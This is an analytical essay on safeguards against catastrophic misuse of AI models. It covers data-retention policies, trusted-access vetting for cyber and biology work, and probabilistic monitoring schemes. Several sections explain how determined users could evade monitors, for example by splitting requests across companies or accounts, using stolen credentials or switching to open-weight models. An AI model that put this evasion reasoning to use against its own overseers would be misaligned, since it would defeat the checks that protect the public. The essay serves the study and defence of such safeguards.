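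Running a large model takes expensive hardware, but an attacker can rent it. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A renter's requests pass through a hosting company, which could choose to monitor them, but a state or well-funded group can avoid this by buying the hardware.

Most people who use open-weight models have legitimate reasons. They may want to keep data on their own machines, adapt a model to a specialized task, or make sure no provider can change or withdraw it. Safety researchers, including AISI's own, also need the weights for some experiments.

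### Customers whose conversations no one keeps

OpenAI normally logs what its business customers' software sends to and receives from its models, and keeps the logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers approved for zero data retention are exempt. This exemption has never covered consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, so it wouldn't hide a lone plotter who uses an ordinary ChatGPT account.

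Some checks still work because they need the conversation only while the model is answering. The model can refuse, and a classifier can block the request. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can stop a suspicious answer partway through. If suspicious answers accumulate, it can restrict the user responsible, or the whole organization if the customer hasn't given each user a separate identifier. OpenAI does keep suspected images of child abuse for review, an exception it makes because the law requires it to report them.

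Investigators, however, can't go back to what a user wrote earlier. They can't read the conversation behind a warning to learn whether a virologist was working on a vaccine. If they learn in October how a group disguised its requests in August, they can't search August's conversations for other groups that did the same. They also can't look for an unusual prompt that several accounts share, which is how Anthropic connected accounts to Alibaba. If they refer someone to the police, they can report that an automated system raised a warning but can't show what the person wrote.

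The customers who want this arrangement are often banks, hospitals and law firms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes what more than 100 of them told the company. If another firm stores their data, they may have to notify all their own customers and change their contracts. Many also work under rules that restrict who may read privileged legal documents, confidential financial information or reports about a drug's side effects. An AI company's reviewer who opened a flagged conversation could break those rules even if the flag was a false positive.

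In June 2026 Anthropic decided that business customers who wanted to use its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns may become visible only across many requests. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read these records, usually after an automatic flag, and they can't alter the log of what they open. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule now also covers versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models, while weaker Claude models keep their old terms.

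Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that Anthropic had predicted the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". OpenAI saw an opening and promised in August to keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. Axios drew the contrast with Anthropic in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

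OpenAI didn't dispute that some dangers show up only across several interactions. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that the company's existing checks for zero-data-retention customers judged each interaction separately. It also announced Private Safety Processing, in which software searches related interactions for patterns while the customer keeps the data. By late November, Anthropic had opened a public test of a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

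| Arrangement | Who keeps the conversations | What the AI company's staff can see after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default for business software | OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | The logged conversation |
| OpenAI's zero data retention | The customer, if anyone | The classifier's warning |
| The same with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The type and severity of the problem |
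| Anthropic's default for Fable and Mythos | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | The flagged conversation |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, for 30 days | The alert without the conversation |

Under Anthropic's new system, the customer holds the encryption keys, and Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that alerts go to the customer's security team as case records containing no prompts or answers. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) adds that even the customer's staff can't read the encrypted safety records directly. They have to judge each alert from the case record and their own systems' logs.

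This could work better than review by Anthropic when the culprit is an employee or someone with a stolen key. A bank knows its employees and what they should be doing, and it can question them. But if the customer is the culprit, the warning goes to the culprit. Anthropic also gets an alert and can restrict the account, though it would have to decide without reading anything. Both companies offer these arrangements only to customers they consider eligible, which should exclude most fake firms. This offers less protection when an eligible firm lets outsiders use its access, as apparently happened with the biological platform.

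OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer to investigate or prevent severe risks, then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. But it has to give the customer written notice first, so a guilty customer would have time to leave. It also can't recover earlier conversations that it never stored.

Neither company has fully closed the gap. Anthropic says effective detection requires stored data, but it is letting some eligible customers use Fable without data storage until they move to the new system. Its classifiers still check all their traffic as it arrives. OpenAI is testing a stricter form of privacy with a few customers. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news article, describes how an isolated part of the hardware handles each request so that OpenAI can't see it even during processing. Automatic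 checks could still run inside such a system, but the company's staff would have to rely on them completely.

### One project spread across several companies

One operation may use several companies' models, as OpenAI found in its investigations and Anthropic saw when Zhipu's employees partly switched to a competitor. Each company's new monitoring system can connect only the requests that reach its own models, so it can't detect the parts of an operation that use another company's.

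A company can miss misuse that is split among several companies. Suppose each company's monitor alerts an investigator once a user has sent six suspicious requests, and a group needs to send twelve to complete its project. If the group sends them all to one company, the monitor alerts an investigator halfway through. If it divides them equally among three companies, each receives four and none investigates. The group doesn't need to plan this, since people often try another chatbot when the first one is unhelpful.

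The obvious remedy is for companies to share warnings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. All its members were American at the time, so the agreement didn't cover the Chinese companies that make the leading open-weight models. Companies also contact one another directly, as OpenAI did about the Kenyan propaganda campaign and Anthropic did about the biological platform.

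These examples show that sharing happens, but not how often or how fast. The Forum and its members don't seem to have published how many warnings they exchange, how long a warning takes to arrive or how often the recipient finds anything. Anthropic hasn't said how soon it warned the others about the biological platform, or whether they banned its operator. He was back on Claude within days, so a warning that took weeks would have described accounts he had already replaced.

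Sharing fingerprints works for known abuse images but is little use here, because a user can word the same question differently for every chatbot. Companies can compare account details instead, but this helps only if the user is careless enough to reuse them.

Privacy makes sharing harder still. A company can justify telling a competitor about a user it has investigated and banned, but not about everyone who has sent four suspicious requests, because nearly all of them are harmless. In the example, each of the three companies has only four suspicious requests. Sharing confirmed cases therefore works better against people one company has already caught than against a group that has divided its work well. Companies could compare weaker signals through an intermediary that learns only which users appear on several lists, but someone would have to run it and decide what counts as suspicious.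 Zero data retention would also leave participating companies with fewer details to compare.

### What partial coverage is worth

Monitoring is useful despite these gaps. The most capable models are still available only through companies that can refuse requests or ban users. Many people also don't bother to hide. The less skilled someone is, the more likely they are to use a familiar chatbot rather than set up their own model.

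AISI treats the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest hosted models before similar abilities spread without safeguards. Suppose a new model can find a certain kind of software flaw, and open-weight models can do the same four months later. If developers take a month to fix the flaws and most users install the updates within two more, those users are protected before the open-weight models catch up. A hospital that finishes updating its computers six months after the new model appears is exposed for two months.

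A four-month delay helps less in biology, because new vaccines, protective equipment and better ventilation can take years to develop and install. The delay still prevents any attack that would have happened in the meantime. In the earlier example with ten plotters a year, safeguards and long delays after bans together prevented 0.15 attacks a year. If an open-weight model offered the same help after four months and every plotter switched to it, those measures would prevent 0.05 attacks in total (0.15 × 4/12). Safeguards on a second generation of models could add another four months of benefit, but only if they withheld help that the first generation couldn't give.

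Even this estimate is too generous when the attacker is a skilled group or a state, because such an attacker can wait for the open-weight model or divide its work from the start. The preparation time helps defenders only if safeguards don't keep them from using the strongest models.

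## Can vetting users in advance do what bans cannot?

Safeguards get in defenders' way. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models in August. A security tester trying to prove that a flaw is dangerous may have to write the same code as a criminal trying to exploit it, and a classifier has only the request to tell them apart.

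Companies have responded with trusted access programs, in which they withhold a sensitive capability until they have checked who the user is and what the work is for. Ordinarily, they let almost anyone in and remove the abusers they find. Someone banned in the ordinary way may need only a new account to return, but someone expelled from a trusted access program needs another identity that passes the checks.

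OpenAI introduced automated identity checks for security work in February 2026 and added higher tiers in April. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

### Programs for computer security

OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals can join only the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that a thief can't copy as he could a password. Daybreak Red is for organizations, which go through stronger verification. Members of either tier may work only on systems they own or have permission to test.

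OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. The public and Blue members can now use Astra with standard safeguards. Only Red members get fewer refusals. They can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialized hacking model, but need separate approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individuals applying for the lowest, Defense Access, show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie, while organizations prove that they are registered businesses. A security firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, among other things. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized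 Access together with the US government. It still forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose in every tier.

Google used a similar approach when it announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. It first gave the model to a select group of defenders through its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). These defenders used it without cyber guardrails, and developers, businesses and consumers were to get it later (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Google planned to use the early testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards before wider release (BOL News, *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*).

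| Tier or program | Who can qualify | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on several general models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Specialized hacking models and fewer refusals from Astra |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming reported flaws |
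| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Authorized break-ins and the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users each | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Google Fairwind | Selected defenders | Early access to Argon without cyber guardrails |

Approved customers may also want to serve customers of their own, whom the AI company hasn't checked. OpenAI lets selected partners build its cyber models into their own products and services, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Anthropic is stricter. A firm can use Claude to do security work for a client, but the client receives only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts some defensive products, but not yet any that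 let users write their own prompts to the model.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the public gets Fable, while vetted users can get Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards for their field. Fable 5.1 can look for flaws in software but can't write exploits for them. Anthropic sends requests for exploits or professional biology research to its less capable Opus models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the same kind of rerouting in the current version.

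This arrangement lets the public use most of a new model immediately. When the first version came out in June, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A security tester or biologist would presumably trigger them far more often.

But because the two products share a model, a jailbreak that fully defeated Fable's safeguards would give anyone what Anthropic reserves for vetted Mythos users, so vetting can't replace classifiers. Anthropic and outside testers looked for jailbreaks in Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and found none that the company rates as critical. Vetting does let a company set its classifiers more strictly for the public, since specialists have another way to get help.

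OpenAI avoids part of this problem with its specialized models. For example, it trained GPT-5.4-Cyber to have additional hacking abilities, so an attacker who defeated the safeguards on an ordinary model wouldn't gain those abilities.

### Programs for biology

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the checks for organizations that want to use its general models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research must fit the institution's mission. The organization promises to have controls against malicious insiders and to name someone responsible for those controls. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects that anyone has misused its access.

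OpenAI has a separate family of biology models called GPT-Rosalind. When it launched them in April, it required organizations to do legitimate research with clear public benefit, have controls against abuse and limit access to approved users in secure environments, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. GPT-Rosalind now has two tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Rosalind Discovery helps with everyday work such as reading the literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. Rosalind Research has stronger models for work at the frontier of biology.

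OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, even though Research users get the stronger models. This is reasonable if the additional vetting of Research users works, but if it fails, a malicious scientist gets a stronger model with less strict monitoring.

Vetted users still face restrictions. An earlier program, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, gave selected institutions more detailed model answers on dual-use subjects but still blocked anything associated with making weapons.

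Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Members use Mythos with some safeguards adjusted for professional research and all others in place. In September only a set of American organizations could use Mythos 5.1. By late November the company was inviting life scientists to apply for access to advanced capabilities, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which doesn't list what applicants have to prove.

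### What banks check

Banks faced a similar problem long before AI companies did. A bank verifies a new customer's identity, works out what that customer's normal activity should look like, and examines high-risk customers more closely. In a personal blog post, *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's cyber program with these steps.

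*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a version of the banks' system for biology, combining identity checks with monitoring. The paper explains that both are needed because a company that only checks identities can't detect gradual misuse, and one that monitors anonymous users can't tell who is responsible. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists, whom they already vet through hiring, training and safety reviews. This would save the AI company work, but it wouldn't protect anyone if the institution itself were running a weapons program.

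Banks' customer checks require staff and cause delays, and people without the right documents may struggle to open an account. Trusted access has similar drawbacks. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has made the longer reviews run late. A firm responding to a break-in can't wait that long, so it has to apply before it needs the help.

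The European payment data suggest that identity checks prevent some fraud, though some criminals get around them by manipulating the real customer. But the data measure fraudulent payments, not how many criminals manage to open accounts, and most thieves can settle for an easier victim. The data are therefore weak evidence about whether vetting would stop someone who wants access to one particular model and is willing to keep trying.

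An AI company also has to judge more than a bank usually does. A passport can establish a virologist's name, and an employer can confirm his job, but neither shows what he will do with an answer. Monitoring has to provide that evidence, but it has gaps even inside the programs. Anthropic normally requires members of its cyber program to let it keep their data, but organizations exempt from this rule for Fable or Mythos can use the program for internal work with zero data retention. OpenAI doesn't include zero data retention with Daybreak approval, and a customer that already has it must set up Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber through the customer's own software.

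### When is a restriction worth the loss?

Any restriction on a dual-use capability takes something from honest users. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the misuse-use tradeoff and propose a way to calculate it:

misuse-use tradeoff = value ratio × targetedness ratio

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

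targetedness ratio = (% of misuses restricted ÷ % of uses restricted) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

Here "uses" means beneficial uses. The value ratio is the total harm divided by the total benefit, and the targetedness ratio is the share of misuse the restriction prevents divided by the share of beneficial use it prevents. Multiplying the two gives the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost. If the result is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it loses in benefits, before counting the expense of running it.

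Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act later, by limiting the damage or punishing the culprit, because people know more by then about what someone did with the model. They think restricting a capability makes sense when these measures are too weak, the possible harm is large and the restriction can be well targeted.

Professional research biology meets the first two conditions. Vaccines and treatments can take years to develop, and punishing the culprit doesn't undo an epidemic. But blocking this work would also deprive honest scientists of useful help. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body, an early step in developing many medicines. Almost half of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15%.

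Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 scientists would each gain $10,000 a year from such a model, or $1 billion in total. Ten other users want to cause mass casualties, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster that would not have happened without the model. The expected harm is $200 million per malicious user, or $2 billion in total, so the value ratio is 2.

Withholding the capability from everyone has a targetedness ratio of 1, so the result is 2. It prevents $2 billion of harm and loses $1 billion of benefit. Vetting is clearly better if it excludes nine of the ten plotters and 20% of the scientists. The result is then 9 (2 × 90 ÷ 20), because vetting prevents $1.8 billion of harm and loses $200 million of benefit.

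But suppose most of the plotters are trained scientists with real jobs, so vetting excludes only two of the ten. The result falls to 2, the same as for a complete ban, but vetting prevents only $400 million of harm and leaves $1.6 billion. Society would then gain more by withholding the capability from everyone. The case for vetting in biology therefore depends heavily on whether the people who want to cause mass casualties have credentials.

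Exploit writing is different because security testers need it constantly and a typical crime using an exploit does far less damage than an epidemic. Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Installing the update would protect a computer, but few organizations update all their computers within half an hour.

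Suppose 50,000 testers each gain $20,000 a year from this ability, while 1,000 criminals each cause an additional $500,000 of damage. The value ratio is 0.5, so withholding the ability from everyone would cost twice as much as it saved. If vetting excludes 80% of the criminals and 20% of the testers, the result is 2, so the restriction saves twice as much as it costs. In this example, the restriction is worthwhile only because of vetting.

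If the excluded criminals switch to an open-weight model that is three-quarters as useful to them, the restriction prevents only a quarter as much harm. The result then drops from 2 to 0.5 if the excluded testers can't switch too, perhaps because their clients forbid it. If the testers switch just as easily, the result stays at 2, but the restriction still prevents much less harm.

None of these numbers are known for real models. An attack on a power grid could also do far more damage than the crimes in the example, so Anthropic has good reason to put such work in a separate tier with fewer users. Anderljung and Hazell also discuss a case in which two researchers used a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules. Within hours the model listed more than 40,000, some predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Anderljung and Hazell favor an approval process for such models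 but think controls outside AI, such as screening orders for chemicals, probably matter more.

### Insiders, thieves and states

Unskilled people with no employer or relevant work are the most likely to fail the checks. The programs are weaker against people who have what the company checks for.

Vetting can miss insiders who would misuse their access. If 200 organizations each filled 75 Red Team seats, 15,000 people would have access. Even if only one in 100,000 such people were willing to misuse it, there would be about a 14% chance that the program included at least one of them. Anthropic requires these organizations to run background checks, but the organizations themselves attest that they have done so. An employee with a clean record could also decide to misuse the access later. The limits on seats reduce the risk, and a named user is easier to investigate than an anonymous one.

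Stolen credentials let an outsider skip the vetting. The hackers who used a victim's API key for three weeks would have found that much harder under the rules of Anthropic's Defense Access program. Anthropic requires organizations in the program to replace their keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys for it on 15 December 2026. When customers' software sends requests to GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts only those from approved network addresses. A thief who controlled an approved employee's computer might still get through, since the requests would come from an approved address.

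States are harder still to keep out, because a state institution can have a real laboratory, qualified staff and published research. Its application might be entirely truthful, and some of the scientists might not know what their work was for. A state could also employ a genuine security firm. The US government takes part in reviewing some applicants, which should help because it may have intelligence that an AI company lacks. Restricting access to trusted countries is a cruder defense that also excludes everyone else in the remaining countries.

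There is little published evidence on how often these weaknesses lead to misuse. Apart from one attempt at copying, none of Anthropic's published cases involved a Fable or Mythos model, but the cases date from December 2025 to August 2026, when only a small group could use Mythos. Anthropic didn't open its three-tier cyber program until October, and as it admits more people, those early cases become less useful for predicting misuse.

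### Who gets left out

Independent researchers can apply for OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower cyber tiers but not for the higher ones. Someone who looks for flaws alone may be as skilled as a large firm's employees but have no organization to apply through. Excluding that person can make everyone less safe if they would have found a flaw before a criminal did. Anderljung and Hazell raise a related concern that if academics can't use the most advanced models, society is worse at discovering what those models can do and where they fail.

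Access can also depend on location. GPT-Rosalind was available only in the United States until September, when OpenAI opened it to eligible organizations worldwide, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Its plan for academic laboratories is still limited to American universities. Even after formal restrictions end, laboratories in poorer countries may find it harder to pay for access or to provide documents that an American company can verify. Some of these laboratories study diseases that are rare in rich countries, so the lost research could be especially valuable.

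Approved users can lose access as well. Anthropic had to suspend Mythos 5 because of US export controls, then restored it for a set of American organizations after the government agreed. A foreign hospital or power company that relied on such a model would have to consider that the US government might cut off its access.

Excluding legitimate scientists can also make enforcement harder. When they use the same unauthorized platforms as dangerous scientists, as may have happened in the chikungunya case, investigators have more innocent people to rule out.

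## Does practice built for spam and fraud scale to catastrophic misuse?

Vetting, classifiers and bans all let some dangerous people through. But someone planning a mass-casualty attack probably has to keep asking for help after gaining access, perhaps for months, and the company has to notice him only once. A spam filter gets a single chance to stop each message, because the message does its harm as soon as it arrives.

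### Many chances to catch one plotter

Aidan O'Gara's *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023) argues that AI companies need models that can withstand jailbreaks. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, agreed with most of this in a comment but thought O'Gara underestimated other defenses. In 2024 he developed the comment into a proposal for managing bioterrorism and cybercrime even if people can still jailbreak the models.

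The proposal depends on Greenblatt's assumption that bioterrorists would need many hours of help from an AI model. He imagines a small team without top experts that keeps getting stuck and relies on the model for advice that a human expert would refuse to give. The team would therefore have to send at least hundreds of requests, and possibly thousands.

Greenblatt would remove the most dangerous biology from the general model's training data and check that the model knows little about it. Scientists who need this knowledge would use a separate version under much closer monitoring. Several monitoring models would look for dangerous requests, people would review the most suspicious ones, and anyone caught would face a ban and possibly a criminal investigation.

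The monitoring doesn't have to be very good. In Greenblatt's example, people can review only 0.1% of requests, and the system catches a competent bioterrorist's request just 5% of the time. If the project takes 100 requests and each has an independent chance of detection, the chance that all of them escape notice is:

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

So a system that misses 95% of the dangerous requests still catches 99.4% of the plotters. The review workload is manageable because only people who need biology use this version. If they send a million requests a day, reviewers read 1,000 of them, which takes about 21 people a full day at ten minutes per request. A scientist who sends 100 harmless requests has about a 10% chance of having at least one read, which is intrusive but much less harmful than a wrongful ban.

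To test the system, Greenblatt would have biologists and jailbreak specialists try to send about 50 varied bioterrorism requests. The testers would know roughly how the defenses work and could practice on a copy. The system would pass only if it was very likely to catch them. If it had a 5% chance of catching each request, they would escape about 8% of the time (0.95^50), so the company might want a higher chance per request.

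Even a 99.4% detection rate would probably let someone through if 200 groups tried. Greenblatt proposes a limit on attempts. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into people who had tried to build a biological weapon with the company's models, the company would have to improve detection substantially or shut the biology version down. The rule is sensible, but it counts only plotters the company has noticed. If detection worked much worse than the company believed, there would be few investigations and the rule would never take effect.

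The calculation is different for cybercrime because thousands of people already hack for a living. A model that isn't vastly better than they are does harm mainly by making their work cheaper. Greenblatt suggests that keeping the damage below $100 million might only require keeping criminal requests below 100,000, which implies about $1,000 of damage per request. The company would manage this risk much as a bank manages fraud, by estimating the total damage and requiring users to prove their identity if it passed a limit.

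Greenblatt acknowledges that privacy could prevent this kind of monitoring on a company's main service. He proposes that people treat requests to powerful models like e-mails to a contractor, which others may read. Business customers with zero data retention expect much more privacy. Customers who retrain a model on their own data could also teach it things that the monitors don't know, so he suggests reserving retraining for large corporate contracts.

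### How many requests does an attack take?

The most serious objection to Greenblatt's proposal is that, at the same 5% detection rate, a project that takes fewer requests is far more likely to escape notice.

| Requests needed | Chance that the company notices none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 300 | about 1 in 5 million |

Greenblatt considers whether between one and 30 very good answers would be enough, for example because they contained a good overall idea or pointed to the ideal source. He doubts that such answers would help much but accepts that the whole argument may depend on this point.

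A critic replied that AI already surpasses human experts in some narrow areas, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. A model that surpassed them at designing weapons might do much of the design work in a few requests. It would also attract states, which have little reason to attack a model no better than the experts they can hire. Greenblatt agreed that his approach might fail in that case. But he thought AI might have transformed the world by then, and that a person could screen every request to a specialized design tool.

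In computer security, models have already become much more capable than Greenblatt's estimate assumed. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. If criminal requests to such a model caused an average of $100,000 of damage each instead of $1,000, then 1,000 requests would use up the $100 million. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers, so it evidently doesn't rely on monitoring alone for its most capable hacking model.

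Another critic worried that bans would drive users to competitors. A biology student temporarily banned over his vaccine research might switch to a company with weaker safeguards, and might even pay more for its service, so companies would profit from ignoring risks. The critic suggested that a company could work with universities and reward students for finding jailbreaks, so that an occasional ban would annoy them less. This might keep some students, but competitors could still attract others. A legal minimum for safeguards would address the problem more directly.

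Greenblatt also concedes that his measures do nothing about open-weight models, which a third critic considered the hard part. This critic, who tests models for biological risks, had retrained an open-weight model and thought its answers far more alarming than anything a search engine supplied. Greenblatt doubted that such models made a weapon even four times easier to build. An experiment would be better evidence than alarming answers, and he proposed one to settle the question. Biology students would do laboratory projects lasting several weeks, half of them with a chatbot, and experts would compare the results.

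### What OpenAI claims for monitoring

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets the company's conditions for releasing dangerous models, makes a claim similar to Greenblatt's. It says that if a model helps with a harmful task, software and human monitors can stop or catch malicious users "before their misuse has achieved an unacceptable scale of harm".

OpenAI may use this claim to justify a release, but would need evidence for the particular model. It could also argue that jailbreaks don't work on the model, or that the people with access won't misuse it. The framework requires at least one of these claims to cover each plausible way of causing severe harm, so in principle monitoring could be the only defense against some kinds of attack.

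OpenAI lists evidence that could support the monitoring claim. OpenAI could measure how many violations the monitors catch, how many of their flags are correct, how quickly reviewers act and how long engineers take to fix a known jailbreak. It could also have testers open as many accounts as they can without getting caught. The last test is especially useful because a group with many accounts can keep operating after one is banned.

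OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't specify what results would be good enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes this omission, particularly because a single type of safeguard may count as sufficient. The framework also doesn't define "unacceptable", so outsiders can't tell when monitoring has failed by OpenAI's own standard.

Other companies are similarly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety documents of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, whereas banks can compare each year's fraud with a known loss per €100,000. The scores measure written commitments, and the companies' actual practice may be better or worse.

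OpenAI's position is also changing. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes several layers of defense, including alignment, isolated test environments, blocking and monitoring. This approach is easier to justify than relying on monitoring alone, provided the layers don't share the same weaknesses.

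### Twenty accounts instead of one

The 0.6% in Greenblatt's example is the chance of escaping detection completely. It is also the chance of finishing the project only if the first detection ends the project. The two chances would differ if, for example, a user split a project of 100 sessions, each with a 5% chance of detection, among 20 accounts that the company can't connect.

Each account runs five sessions and has a 77% chance (0.95^5) of avoiding a ban, so the company bans an average of 4.5 of the 20 accounts. If it bans an account only after the session in which it detects the misuse, the plotters still complete about 90 of their 100 sessions. They need about two more accounts to finish the rest.

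The company still has a 99.4% chance of detecting something. Whether this does any good depends on what its investigators can learn from a banned account. If they have a 30% chance each time of identifying the person or finding the other accounts, the chance that they expose the project is:

1 − (1 − 0.226 × 0.3)^20 ≈ 75%

Here 0.226 is the chance that the company detects a particular account. If investigators succeed only 10% of the time, the chance of exposing the project falls to 37%. Doubling their success rate to 20% would raise that chance to 60%, slightly more than the 57% from doubling the monitor's detection rate instead. Detection therefore has to lead to stopping the person or the project, and better investigation can help as much as a better classifier.

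Plotters also have to be exposed before they have what they need. A police referral can help, because an arrest stops someone from using any company's model. Companies can also make it easier to link accounts to people, as OpenAI is doing with its approval rule for intermediaries. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that apps don't need approval just for building a model into their own features, so there are still many accounts through which OpenAI can't easily identify the person asking.

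Sessions also aren't independent, because some groups' questions may resemble ordinary research from beginning to end. If the monitor catches 10% of sessions from half of all groups and none from the other half, its average detection rate is still 5%, but the groups it never catches will finish unnoticed, however many sessions they need.

The bird flu researcher whom Anthropic banned had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude before the ban. If each message had carried an independent 5% chance of leading to a ban, the chance of lasting even 200 messages would have been about 1 in 29,000. The case shows that a long project on a dangerous subject doesn't necessarily trigger a ban early. We can't infer from it how often Anthropic would catch a bioterrorist, because the researcher was using weak models and nobody has shown that the project was malicious.

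### Ten thousand nuisances or a tenth of a catastrophe

A filter that blocks 99% of a million spam messages lets 10,000 through. If each wastes five seconds, the total loss is about 14 hours. Now assume that people start 50 serious mass-casualty plots a year, that each would have a 2% chance of success without interference, and that AI companies stop 90% of them:

50 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1 catastrophes a year

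Without the companies' work there would be one catastrophe a year, and they prevent nine in ten. Few security measures do as well. But that still leaves an average of one catastrophe a decade, which means about a 63% chance of at least one within ten years, and each could kill thousands of people. To reduce the rate to one a century, the companies would have to stop 99% of plots.

AI companies don't have to prevent catastrophic misuse alone. If they stopped only 90% of plots, cutting each remaining plot's chance of success from 2% to 0.2% would have the same effect as stopping 99%. Laboratories that screen orders, police who investigate suspicious purchases and hospitals that detect an outbreak early can all contribute. In 2018, German police arrested an Islamic State sympathizer in Cologne who had made poison, after a tip about material he had bought online. The fact that no loss is tolerable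 is therefore a strong argument against relying on one defense, but it doesn't mean that each defense has to be perfect.

The calculation is also too optimistic because it treats all plots alike. A company with a high detection rate could still miss most of the danger if the plots it misses are the ones most likely to succeed. Suppose 40 of the 50 plots come from unskilled people and have a 0.5% chance of success each, while ten come from skilled groups and have an 8% chance each. The average is still 2%. If the companies stop all 40 unskilled plots and half of the skilled ones, they again stop 90%, but the five they miss produce 0.4 catastrophes a year, four times as many as before.

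Competition can also raise the accepted level of risk. OpenAI's framework says it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. These are real constraints, but Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. If that happened, a few more successful plots would be intolerable in a way that a little more spam wouldn't.

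### Few examples and patient attackers

Spam filters improve by learning from millions of messages, but engineers trying to detect bioterrorists have very few cases to learn from. Members of a cult poisoned 751 people in Oregon in 1984. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 without causing any casualties, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. None of these attackers used a chatbot, so their cases don't show what a bioterrorist would ask one.

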